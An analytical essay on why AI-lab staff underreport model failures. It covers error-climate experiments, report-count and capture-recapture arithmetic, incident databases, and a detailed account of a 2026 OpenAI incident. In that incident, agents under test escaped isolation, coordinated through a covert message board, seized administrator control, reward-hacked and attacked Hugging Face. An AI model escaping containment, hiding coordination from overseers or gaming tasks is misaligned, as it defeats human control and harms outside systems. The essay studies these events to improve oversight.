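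To test whether an error climate improves performance, researchers have to create one. *How to Induce an Error Management Climate*, a 2022 experiment, did this with 180 students at a German university, in 60 newly formed teams. Each team had ten minutes to build the tallest tower it could from dry spaghetti, with a marshmallow on top, and another ten to build a track that would keep a marble rolling for as long as possible.

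The researchers told a third of the teams to "be happy because you made an error" if the tower collapsed. They told another third that the most successful teams made the most errors. They told the rest that errors waste time and cause stress. Teams in the first two groups rated their error management climate higher than the last group did and performed better, with standardized effects of 0.36 and 0.29. The two kinds of encouragement worked about equally well.

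Klamar, Horvath and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Error Management Culture*, got a less promising result from two similar experiments. In the first, 136 students ranked equipment by its usefulness for surviving on the moon and then at sea. Encouraging errors greatly improved teams' ratings of their climate, but teams with better ratings did not come closer to the experts' rankings.

In the second experiment, 309 American workers wrote a marketing plan in teams of two or three over online chat. Encouraging errors improved the perceived climate only when participants also wrote down principles such as talking about errors openly. It had no direct effect on the quality or number of their ideas. Klamar and colleagues found an indirect effect through communication, which they measured by counting the words each team exchanged.

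Because the researchers assigned teams at random, these experiments can show that a few minutes of instruction change how people describe their team and, on some tasks, how well it performs. But teams rated their climate after finishing the tasks, and a team that built a tall tower may have remembered its discussions more favorably because it did well, so the experiments don't establish that the climate itself caused the better performance. They also had no group that heard nothing about errors, so it is unclear whether encouragement helped or the warning against errors did harm.

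The experiments are even less informative about concealment. When a spaghetti tower collapses, everyone on the team sees it, so nobody has to decide whether to report it. The invented engineer, by contrast, is alone with a log marked "pass". The experimental teams are also made up of strangers who will part within the hour and have little power over anyone's career.

Experiments in real organizations would be a better test, but most of the organizations that the 2022 experiment's researchers approached refused because they feared the risks. None of the nine studies that Montgomery and colleagues reviewed was a randomized trial. One followed operating-room staff through a teamwork training program and found that the error rate tended to fall but psychological safety did not change significantly. The evidence that blame makes people at work report less therefore comes mainly from correlations,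 interviews and employees' own accounts. Most of it suggests that blame does reduce reporting, but it does not show by how much.

### The arithmetic of a report count

The number of reports an organization receives is the product of three quantities:

reports = failures × share noticed × share of noticed failures reported

The last of these is the reporting rate. Invented figures for two AI labs show how misleading the number of reports can be.

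| | Failures | Share noticed | Reporting rate | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 100 | 80% | 75% | 60 |
| Lab B | 200 | 60% | 20% | 24 |
| Lab A after it punishes someone for a report | 100 | 80% | 25% | 20 |
| Lab B after it improves its models and its error climate | 150 | 60% | 60% | 54 |

Anyone comparing the first two rows by number of reports would think Lab A had two and a half times as many failures as Lab B, when it actually had half as many. Lab B's management is also unaware of 176 failures, compared with 40 at Lab A.

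A single lab can make the same mistake when it compares one year with the next. In the third row, Lab A's reports fall by two-thirds although its models fail as often as before. In the fourth, Lab B's failures fall by a quarter, but its reports more than double. An executive who sees only the reports would congratulate Lab A and might tell Lab B to undo its improvements.

The punishment in the third row would probably lower the share noticed as well, because engineers who expect trouble read fewer logs.

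Labs also differ in how much they test. Edmondson's investigators counted errors per 1,000 patient days so that busy and quiet units could be compared. An AI developer could count failures per 1,000 test runs. A lab would then not look worse just because it runs more tests, but the rate would still leave out failures that staff overlook or conceal.

If serious failures are harder to hide than harmless ones, a team that reports only serious ones is probably missing many other failures. Most reported incidents in the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite were harmless, so a hospital where only a fifth were harmless would have reason to suspect underreporting. The comparison is rough, though, because a team with a larger share of serious reports may do more dangerous work.

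### Estimating the failures nobody reported

An organization can do better if it has a second, independent way of finding failures. Suppose staff at a lab report 30 failures in a month, an audit of the same month's transcripts finds 60, and 15 appear on both lists. Staff reported 15 of the 60 failures that the audit found, or 25 percent. If they also reported 25 percent of the failures that the audit missed, their 30 reports are a quarter of the total, which is therefore about 120:

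total ≈ (staff reports × audit findings) / failures on both lists = (30 × 60) / 15 = 120

The two lists together contain 75 different failures, so about 45 are on neither. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch has marks.

The estimate is sensitive to how many failures appear on both lists. With 10 it would be 180, and with 20 it would be 90. The lab also has to recognize when a report and an audit finding describe the same event, which is difficult if one test produces many similar failures.

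The estimate assumes that the audit is equally likely to find a failure whether or not staff reported it. This can be false even if auditors and staff never speak to each other. Suppose there are 200 failures, 100 obvious and 100 subtle. Staff report half of the obvious ones and a tenth of the subtle ones, and the audit independently finds the same share of each.

Each list then contains 60 failures. They have 26 in common, 25 obvious and one subtle, so the estimate is (60 × 60) / 26, or about 138. This is too low because both lists contain mostly obvious failures. Estimating each group separately gives 100 obvious and 100 subtle failures, which is correct. In practice, the estimate for subtle failures would be unreliable because it depends on a single failure appearing on both lists.

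The estimate can also be too high if auditors concentrate on runs that nobody reported. If there are really 120 failures, of which staff report 30 and the audit finds 60, the overlap might fall from 15 to 5. That would raise the estimate from 120 to 360.

For AI developers, the estimate seems more likely to be too low than too high. Engineers and auditors may both look less closely at a run that test software has marked as a pass, and an automated alert may bring the same failures to both. Gaps in the audit can also lower the estimate. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed a set of them, and if staff are also less likely to read the transcripts that a search misses, many of the failures in them will be on neither list. Developers can reduce the bias by having people who have not seen the staff reports check a random sample of runs.

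*Psychosocial safety climate, emotional exhaustion, and work injuries in healthcare workplaces* (2017) compares a survey of 214 hospital employees in 18 teams with the hospital's official injury register. A survey can reveal injuries missing from the register, but some employees who hide an injury from their employer may also leave it out of a survey.

The method cannot show why staff did not report a failure. The 25 percent in the example is the share of failures staff noticed multiplied by the share of those they reported. If staff noticed only 25 percent of the failures and reported every one, the lab needs better monitoring and more time for reading logs. If they noticed all of them but reported only a quarter, they are afraid to report or think reporting is futile. The lab could ask staff anonymously whether they had seen particular failures from the audit, although some people may not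 trust that their answers are anonymous.

### What public AI incident databases count

People outside AI companies mostly have to rely on public databases. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyzed one of the largest, the AI Incident Database, whose founders took inspiration from aviation. In March 2025 the database contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them, mainly from news and trade media. Typical entries included Tesla crashes and deepfake scams.

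In the database, a "report" usually means a news article, not a warning from an employee. A single incident can have up to 58 reports, so the number of reports partly measures press interest in the story. The incident count is incomplete, because even a failure that becomes public enters the database only if someone submits it and an editor accepts it.

The hypothetical engineer's test log would almost certainly never reach the database. The database accepts near misses as well as harm, but a near miss inside a company rarely becomes news. It therefore lacks most failures that developers catch before release and many harmless ones that occur afterwards.

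Ranking companies by their number of entries would be a mistake. A well-known company attracts more reporters than an obscure one, and a company that publishes its own failures, as OpenAI did with six incidents, can look worse than one that publishes nothing. A company with no entries may resemble Lab A or Lab B, or it may not interest journalists.

Trends over time are also hard to interpret. More entries could mean that AI is failing more often, that more people are using it, or that newspapers have become more interested. The count also depends on a few very active volunteers. Richards and colleagues found that most people who submit to the database do so once, while a handful have submitted hundreds of reports each. The most active have worked with the database as editors. If one of them stopped, the number of new entries could fall without any change in how AI systems behave.

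The press reports also seldom contain enough technical detail for another developer to avoid the same failure. Aviation databases have specialist investigators, but the AI Incident Database mostly depends on what journalists can find out. Since 2023 its editors have recorded official responses from developers and deployers, hoping to learn more. Only 5.8 percent of new incidents have a recorded response, and many incidents involving major technology companies drew little or no formal response.

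Richards and colleagues accept that the database has fallen short of its original purpose, but argue that it is a good record of how companies, victims and lawmakers react to AI failures. It can also show that a certain kind of failure has happened at least once, which helps developers decide what to test for.

Comparing it with a second public database would not give a reliable estimate of all AI failures. The other prominent collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies database, also draws mainly on the news, so both are likely to include a widely covered crash and miss a failure that stayed inside a company. The large overlap would make the estimate too low, and it would not count failures that no journalist could have heard about.

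## What happened to early warnings inside OpenAI in 2026

Public databases contain little about what happens inside a company between a failure and its disclosure. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is an exception because the company later published a timeline of what its staff had noticed. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test for hacking ability left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026), based on a joint investigation with Redwood Research, states that 700 AI agents joined the attack.

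People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem up to six weeks earlier. The company's account is reliable on what they saw and when, but less so on their motives, because OpenAI wrote it about itself, with outside lawyers closely involved in the response.

### From late May to July

OpenAI published its technical report on August 26. The models were running as agents, programs that take many steps on their own. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they left one another notes in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software.

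| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Whatever the team did, the leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board |
| June 27 | An alert about agents scanning the internal network, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
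| July 5 | Artifactory had crashed, and someone had taken administrator control of it | Staff took it offline and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials | Staff began stopping the test the same day |

On June 27 the responders traced an odd signal on the network to a particular test and recognized that its agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other systems. This was two weeks before the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue, or who received their advice.

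The July 5 repair was thorough. Staff removed a password that all the agents shared, blocked the weak points they had found and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. Rebuilding the service also happened to wipe the message board. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know the board existed or why it mattered, although the May team had seen it and the June responders had identified it. By July 8 the agents had built another board.

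Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Even on July 19, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the test, during which the agents took administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems. Staff connected the two investigations on July 20, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21.

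OpenAI published two accounts of the missed signals on August 26. In the technical report, the company wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post for a wider audience, uses "should" instead of "could". The difference matters because "could" leaves open whether anyone made a mistake. The blog post also attributes the incident partly to weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings.

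### The emails to executives

On September 29, the New York Times reported a still earlier warning in an article that Business Standard also ran, as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives to say they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

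The Times saw the messages, so the exchange is well supported, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the employees' word. Their concern was justified on at least one point. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its software for checking models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior was not running on the tests involved in the incident.

Unlike the observations of May and June, the emails concerned a weak safeguard rather than a particular failure. Executives could therefore weigh a general worry against a release date without having to explain away anything a model had done.

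OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every security report and concern seriously and has dedicated internal channels for raising them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article. He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its research and recognized that it needed to improve faster. But a better channel would not have helped the two employees, because their emails had already reached top executives. Outside researchers who found security flaws at OpenAI also told the Times that the company at first disregarded them, while Pusateri said it acts on such reports immediately.

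### Why the warnings did not stop the tests

OpenAI's staff seem to have lacked a category for what they saw. Agents had broken into a server to swap notes and cheat on a test, which made the event both a security incident, like any intrusion on the company's servers, and an alignment problem, like the cheating that researchers expect to meet and correct in training. On July 5 the responders fixed what a security team would look for, but did not address why agents meant to work alone were cooperating. OpenAI concluded that such behavior does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories".

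OpenAI's written rules allowed the same confusion. The company had an incident response plan for AI safety, but it is only now developing rules for which kinds of model behavior require escalation. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applied its processes for the most serious risks to externally released models, but only "in some cases" to models used internally. The model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, OpenAI said of a similar incident that neither it nor other AI researchers had a clear standard for reporting misalignment.

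Unclear categories are a convenient explanation for the company because they put nobody at fault. But this explanation fits what the responders repaired in July, and what they left alone, better than any other.

A lack of authority explains less of what happened to the warnings. Responders took Artifactory offline on July 5 and began shutting down the test on July 19, so they could act when they considered a problem serious. Doubtful cases were harder for them. On June 27 the on-call staff only gave advice, which suggests that the decision belonged to someone else. Hacking tests resumed on July 7 even though the leaders of the response did not know about the message board. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were vague.

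Staff may also have grown used to models misbehaving. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of process the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, they came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk, and worse damage later alarmed them less. In Vaughan's account, this can happen without anyone hiding anything or knowingly breaking a rule.

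AI developers have similar reasons to relax. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task, as a common problem in training, and it had patched the vast majority of the cases it had observed. A network scan during a hacking test can also look like the test working as planned. In July, the blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that "We have become numb to all this," referring to other failures OpenAI had disclosed. This is an outsider's view of the field, and it isn't evidence of what the on-call staff were thinking.

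Vaughan's explanation also requires that people saw the same warning sign repeatedly and lowered their standards each time. OpenAI's account describes only two occasions before July when staff saw the message board, and they may have involved different people. Persistent escape attempts were also fairly new. In a July post about another model, OpenAI wrote that previous models had stopped when they met a barrier, while this one often kept looking for a way around it. According to thezvi, the company suspended internal use of that model while it built new safeguards, which a company that had stopped caring would not do. Staff may have thought the June alert was milder than it was because they were used to ordinary cheating, but the evidence for this is indirect.

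There is direct evidence of schedule pressure only in the case of the emails, where the executives gave the release date as their reason. Nothing in the published record connects the June 27 advice to a deadline. Tests resumed two days after staff discovered that someone had taken administrator control of an important server. Resuming so soon could be a sign of haste, but it could equally mean that staff trusted the repair.

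The record contains little evidence that people were afraid to speak up. The on-call staff gave their assessment of the alert, and the two employees wrote to people who could have ended their careers. But the record includes only what people noticed and mentioned. An engineer who saw the message board in June and closed the log without telling anyone would not appear in it, so it cannot show that nobody was afraid.

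A sense that warnings are futile is more likely to be a result of these events than a cause. The two employees learned that a warning did not change the schedule, and any colleagues they told would have had less reason to raise concerns. There is no sign that the May team or the June responders knew about the emails.

### What hindsight distorts

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how easy it was to predict, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The bias can also distort how they retell the events. In *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May "and let the evaluation run". This merges two events a month apart. One team saw forbidden internet access in late May, and on-call staff let a test continue on June 27. Merging them suggests that people watched an escape and did nothing,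 but OpenAI's account does not show that anyone had both pieces of information.

The June responders also had to judge a network scan and some improvised notes without knowing that the agents could already create their own accounts on the Artifactory server. The agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the day before the alert, but staff found evidence of this only on July 5.

Stopping the test that day might not have prevented the attack either, because the July agents escaped through a different flaw, in the rebuilt service. A strong response to the late May observation might have achieved more. OpenAI trained the model mainly responsible for the attack while agents could use the message board and reach the internet, and training rewarded some of the model's improvised ways of communicating. Closing those routes sooner could have changed what the model learned.

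Judging the June decision fairly also requires knowing how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. If 100 hacking tests had set off the same alert and only one had led to damage, letting the test run might have been a reasonable decision that turned out badly. If such alerts were rare, the decision is harder to defend. OpenAI's report does not say how many were harmless.

OpenAI's own reconstruction should also be read cautiously. The company found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this type of behavior in later reviews, which may have made the result look better. An alert had already arrived on June 27, two weeks before the breach, so another would have helped only if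 people had responded to it differently.

### Who can stop a run now

OpenAI is adding a misalignment procedure to its incident response plan, with severity levels that determine when staff must escalate. The triggers include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents, both of which the May team saw. The procedure is also meant to settle which teams must take part, and who decides whether to pause or restart a run and whether to notify outsiders. It covers employees' concerns as well as automated alerts.

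The most important change is that staff are now expected to pause an activity when they are unsure about a severe alert. The monitoring system pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts, and they have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false before OpenAI expects a pause. On June 27, the test continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, responders no longer have to argue for a delay, which should make the decision less personal.

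The rule can lead to unnecessary pauses. Suppose a lab receives 40 severe alerts in a month, and 39 of them are false. If staff can clear 30 of the false ones within half an hour, they have to pause ten runs, nine of them unnecessarily. After a few months of this, staff may begin to assume that the next alert is false too and clear it without much checking, which is the habit Vaughan described.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring also adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. The post, dated August 18, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which models learn from rewards) for the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, and the company acknowledged "great cost and delays" to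 its research.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its AI development over safety concerns. The company said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also found that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the attack, posed a critical cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI's policy required a pause at that level.

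The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent in training got past a network filter and reached a public chatbot. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run and decided not to restart it. It then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety argument had assumed the models could not reach the live internet, which was no longer true.

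OpenAI considered this event less serious than the earlier ones, yet it responded much more quickly and broadly than it had in June. The new process probably explains part of this, but outside pressure may have contributed too. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites, when lawmakers were already pressing AI companies to slow down. The pause ended on October 1.

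Permission to stop a run is of little use if the controls don't work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch failed in September. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that by November 18 the company could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, trained its models offline, and automatically stopped any job whose model reached the internet.

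OpenAI has added another check before training continues. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. If a company enforces such a rule, somebody has to write down why a run is safe. An engineer who finds something strange in a log can then challenge a specific claim instead of arguing against the whole schedule.

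### What a costly pause teaches staff

Employees who lived through these pauses could conclude that the company takes failures seriously, or that mentioning a failure can make hundreds of colleagues lose weeks of work. Both conclusions fit the earlier calculation, which compares the value of reporting (V) with a penalty (R) that includes the burden on colleagues (L).

Suppose a pause raises V from 2 to 6, because it shows that the company will act, but also raises L from 10 to 16. With no personal sanction and the burden again weighted at 0.5, R rises from 5 to 8. An engineer who has witnessed someone else's failure would still lose by reporting it, although by 2 instead of 3. If the company also moves its deadlines so that her colleagues don't have to make up the lost time, L falls back to 10, R returns to 5, and she reports.

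These numbers are invented, and the real effect depends on what staff think caused the pauses. As far as the published accounts show, neither pause began with an employee's warning, so staff have not seen a colleague's concern lead to a pause. The August pause followed the attack and the findings about Astra, and the September pause followed an automated alert. OpenAI also said that the August safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, which made it harder for staff to see the pause as a response to the signals they had missed.

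People at OpenAI have seen how much disruption a problem can cause if it is left to grow. Stopping one test on June 27 would have delayed one set of results. The August pause held up training on several models for two weeks, and the largest run for longer. An employee who expects a proportionate response has good reason to report a small problem early, but one who expects any report to freeze training across the company has reason to wait until she is certain. By then the problem may be much larger.

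Comparing the number of reports before and after the pauses would not show which lesson staff learned, because OpenAI's new monitors find failures that people once had to notice themselves, and models that are not running produce no failures to report. Staff may also pay more attention to what happens to individuals than to training runs. By early October, OpenAI had dismissed three employees who say it punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

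## Dismissals, secrecy agreements and legal protection for employees

Most employees never report a serious failure themselves, so they learn the consequences of reporting by watching the people who do. One dismissal can therefore affect hundreds of colleagues. Treviño (1992), in *The Social Effects of Punishment in Organizations*, argued that coworkers who see a punishment judge whether the person deserved it. A punishment they consider deserved can strengthen the rule the person broke, but if they think the company punished someone for being candid, they are likely to become less candid themselves.

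People who report wrongdoing often say they suffered for it, though the share who say so depends heavily on whom researchers ask. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Among employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82 percent said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. These frauds were large enough to become public scandals, so the figure is weak evidence of what happens to an engineer who shows her manager a strange log.

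Reported rates of retaliation are lower but still high in surveys of ordinary employees. Among American employees who had reported misconduct, the share who said they suffered retaliation rose from 44 percent in 2017 to 79 percent in 2020, according to the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a nonprofit research group. Over the same period, the share of witnesses who reported misconduct also rose, from 69 to 86 percent. Retaliation evidently does not determine reporting on its own, although people who see a colleague suffer it may change their behavior only later.

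### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed safety employees Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on October 1, 2026. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

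The case reportedly began with a leak. On September 1, The Information, a technology news site, published an article about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that raised concerns about whether people could still monitor the model's reasoning. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's security staff looked for the source by calling the three researchers into meetings that month. The staff asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Their chats with him reportedly used disappearing messages.

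OpenAI has explained the dismissals publicly only in general terms. It first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures and broken the trust essential to its work. On October 9 it referred to a "thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's denial that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Huo that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

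The three deny leaking to The Information and say the stated reasons are pretexts. They gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, published on October 8 (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*), and in social media posts.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that in his exit call the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He had been coordinating work between companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

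Wang wrote that OpenAI's reason for dismissing her was her access to an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. If this account is complete, OpenAI dismissed someone over a mistake she had reported herself, which could easily discourage her former colleagues from admitting theirs. OpenAI may know of something the letter leaves out, but it has not described her conduct publicly.

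OpenAI also gave Huo a memo that an unnamed research leader had shared with staff on October 7. The memo "strongly" agreed with the three employees' recommendations to preserve the ability to monitor models, support open discussion with outside researchers, and keep the promise to bring in outside safety auditors. It also denied that the company fires employees for raising concerns.

### What remains unknown

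Both sides may be sincere. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties and the use of non-approved communication channels as misconduct. If the Signal chats were about work, OpenAI could have found a violation even if no important secret got out. But according to the letter, the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was working on it. That account conflicts with OpenAI's claim that the three broke clear policies. The disappearing messages may make the dispute impossible to settle, since perhaps neither side has a full record of the chats.

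Some evidence suggests that OpenAI does not punish all dissent. In July, 394 of its employees signed a petition calling on AI companies to slow the development of their most advanced models, and there is no public sign that it dismissed anyone for signing. Korbak and colleagues write that staff could disagree openly until the week of the dismissals. Their fear mainly concerns working with outsiders, which two of the three say OpenAI cited as the reason for dismissing them.

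OpenAI has not disclosed which rules each person broke, what information was involved or who received it. It is also not known whether other employees did the same things and kept their jobs. Nobody has published figures on whether OpenAI's staff have raised fewer concerns since October. The claim that colleagues are now afraid comes from the people the company dismissed, who know those colleagues well but also have an interest in how the public sees the dispute.

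On October 29, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives sent OpenAI a letter asking what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested a promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They asked for answers by November 13, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

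### Why an unexplained dismissal deters reporting

Even if OpenAI was right that all three employees had seriously broken its rules, the dismissals could make other employees less willing to report failures, because they can't tell a justified dismissal from an unjustified one.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how. An engineer at the hypothetical AI developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that her company punishes candor. If it does, she would expect to see it dismiss an outspoken safety researcher without explanation in a given year with a probability of 60 percent. If it punishes only real misconduct, she would still expect to see such a dismissal with a probability of 10 percent. Then it happens. By Bayes' rule, the chance that her company punishes candor is now

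(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.24

or 24 percent. She still thinks the company is probably honest. But if losing her job would cost her 40 on the scale used earlier, the expected penalty for reporting (R) has risen from 2 to 9.6. If reporting is worth 3 to her, she would have spoken up before the dismissal and now stays quiet.

A specific explanation could lower her estimate of the risk of reporting failures. If the company showed that the researcher had sold secrets to a competitor, she would learn little from the dismissal about what happens to people who report failures. A general phrase such as "breach of trust" would lower her estimate much less, because a company could also use it when it punished someone for reporting a failure.

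Employees also need to know what they may share with outsiders. Someone who sends test logs to an outside evaluator has to decide which details to include. If she learns that a colleague lost his job over his contact with the same evaluator, but not what he did wrong, it is safest for her to send less, even when the rules would allow more. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

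A company may have good reasons for not explaining itself. Details could invade an employee's privacy, weaken the company's position in a lawsuit or lead to a defamation claim. When the dispute is about a secret, describing what someone disclosed may reveal it again. The company may also want to keep secret how it finds leaks. In this case the former employees have published their own accounts, and Balesni invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns. Privacy is therefore a weaker reason for silence than usual, although the other reasons may still apply.

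Silence can also let rumors spread. The letter mentions a rumor at OpenAI that someone had shared a board-level memo. The three say the company never accused them of this. Employees who hear several versions of why someone was dismissed may prepare for the worst one.

### The secrecy agreements of 2024

OpenAI's employees also had a past dismissal to consider. In April 2024 the company fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal, he disputed this and said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi acknowledges that the detailed public account of the dismissal comes mostly from Aschenbrenner himself.

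The next month, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares in the company's value that they had already earned, which for some was most of what they owned. The agreements also barred signers from revealing that the agreements existed. In the earlier calculation, OpenAI had attached a very large R to public criticism, and it still applied after employees left.

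After the report, OpenAI dropped the terms, released most former employees from them and said it would not take away vested equity. This removed the financial penalty, but people had already withheld warnings while the terms were in force.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because these focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to make four commitments:

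- not to enforce agreements that stop people from criticizing a company over risks
- to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the whistleblowers for offering few details. The criticism is fair in that readers could not judge how serious the concerns were. But people bound by confidentiality agreements may be unable to give the details that would make their warning convincing.

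Fortune (2024) reported a similar complaint from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter. He described a "chilling effect" on employees trying to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was considered appropriate to publish. The three employees dismissed in 2026 describe a much more open company. OpenAI may have changed in two years, or experiences may have varied widely between teams, as Edmondson found at the furniture manufacturer.

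### What company policies promise

OpenAI's current policy on raising concerns, dated January 12, 2026, partly meets the requests in the 2024 letter. It applies to everyone who works for the company, including contractors, and bans retaliation, which it defines to include isolating someone as well as firing them. It covers "AI safety concerns" separately from misconduct. These include unsafe model behavior, weak monitoring and gaps in the launch process, even if no law or rule was broken.

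In the invented case, such a policy would clearly protect the engineer who tells her manager that the model logged in with a password it found. She only has to reasonably believe that the concern needs more attention. If she doesn't trust her manager, she can use an anonymous reporting line run by the compliance team. That team can pass her report to senior leaders or to the board's safety committee.

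OpenAI handles safety concerns less formally than reports of misconduct. When an employee reports misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. In some kinds of case, including retaliation, it may check on the employee 30 to 45 days after the investigation ends. When an employee raises a safety concern, the compliance team and technical experts review whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They tell the employee when the review is over, but the policy sets no deadline.

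This difference exists because whether a model is safe enough to release is often a matter of judgment, and an investigator looking for a guilty party would be the wrong person to decide it. But a reviewer could find that the right people had made the decision even when they had put the schedule ahead of a warning, as OpenAI's executives did before the July attack. The policy protects the employee who gave the warning from punishment, but it does little to keep such warnings from being futile.

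OpenAI's policy also doesn't meet the 2024 letter's request for an independent organization that employees could turn to. Employees may go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling OpenAI first, but the policy doesn't protect an employee who gives confidential information to METR or Redwood Research without authorization. That employee may be guilty of misconduct. The October dispute concerns disclosure to organizations that the policy doesn't cover.

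Anthropic has a narrower channel. Since October 2024, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, has let staff anonymously report possible noncompliance with that policy. Anthropic also committed not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. The noncompliance channel works well when a team skips a required test, but less well for the invented login, because a model can use a password it found without anyone at the company having broken the policy. An employee there would probably raise the incident with her manager instead, and her protection would then depend more on the team's climate.

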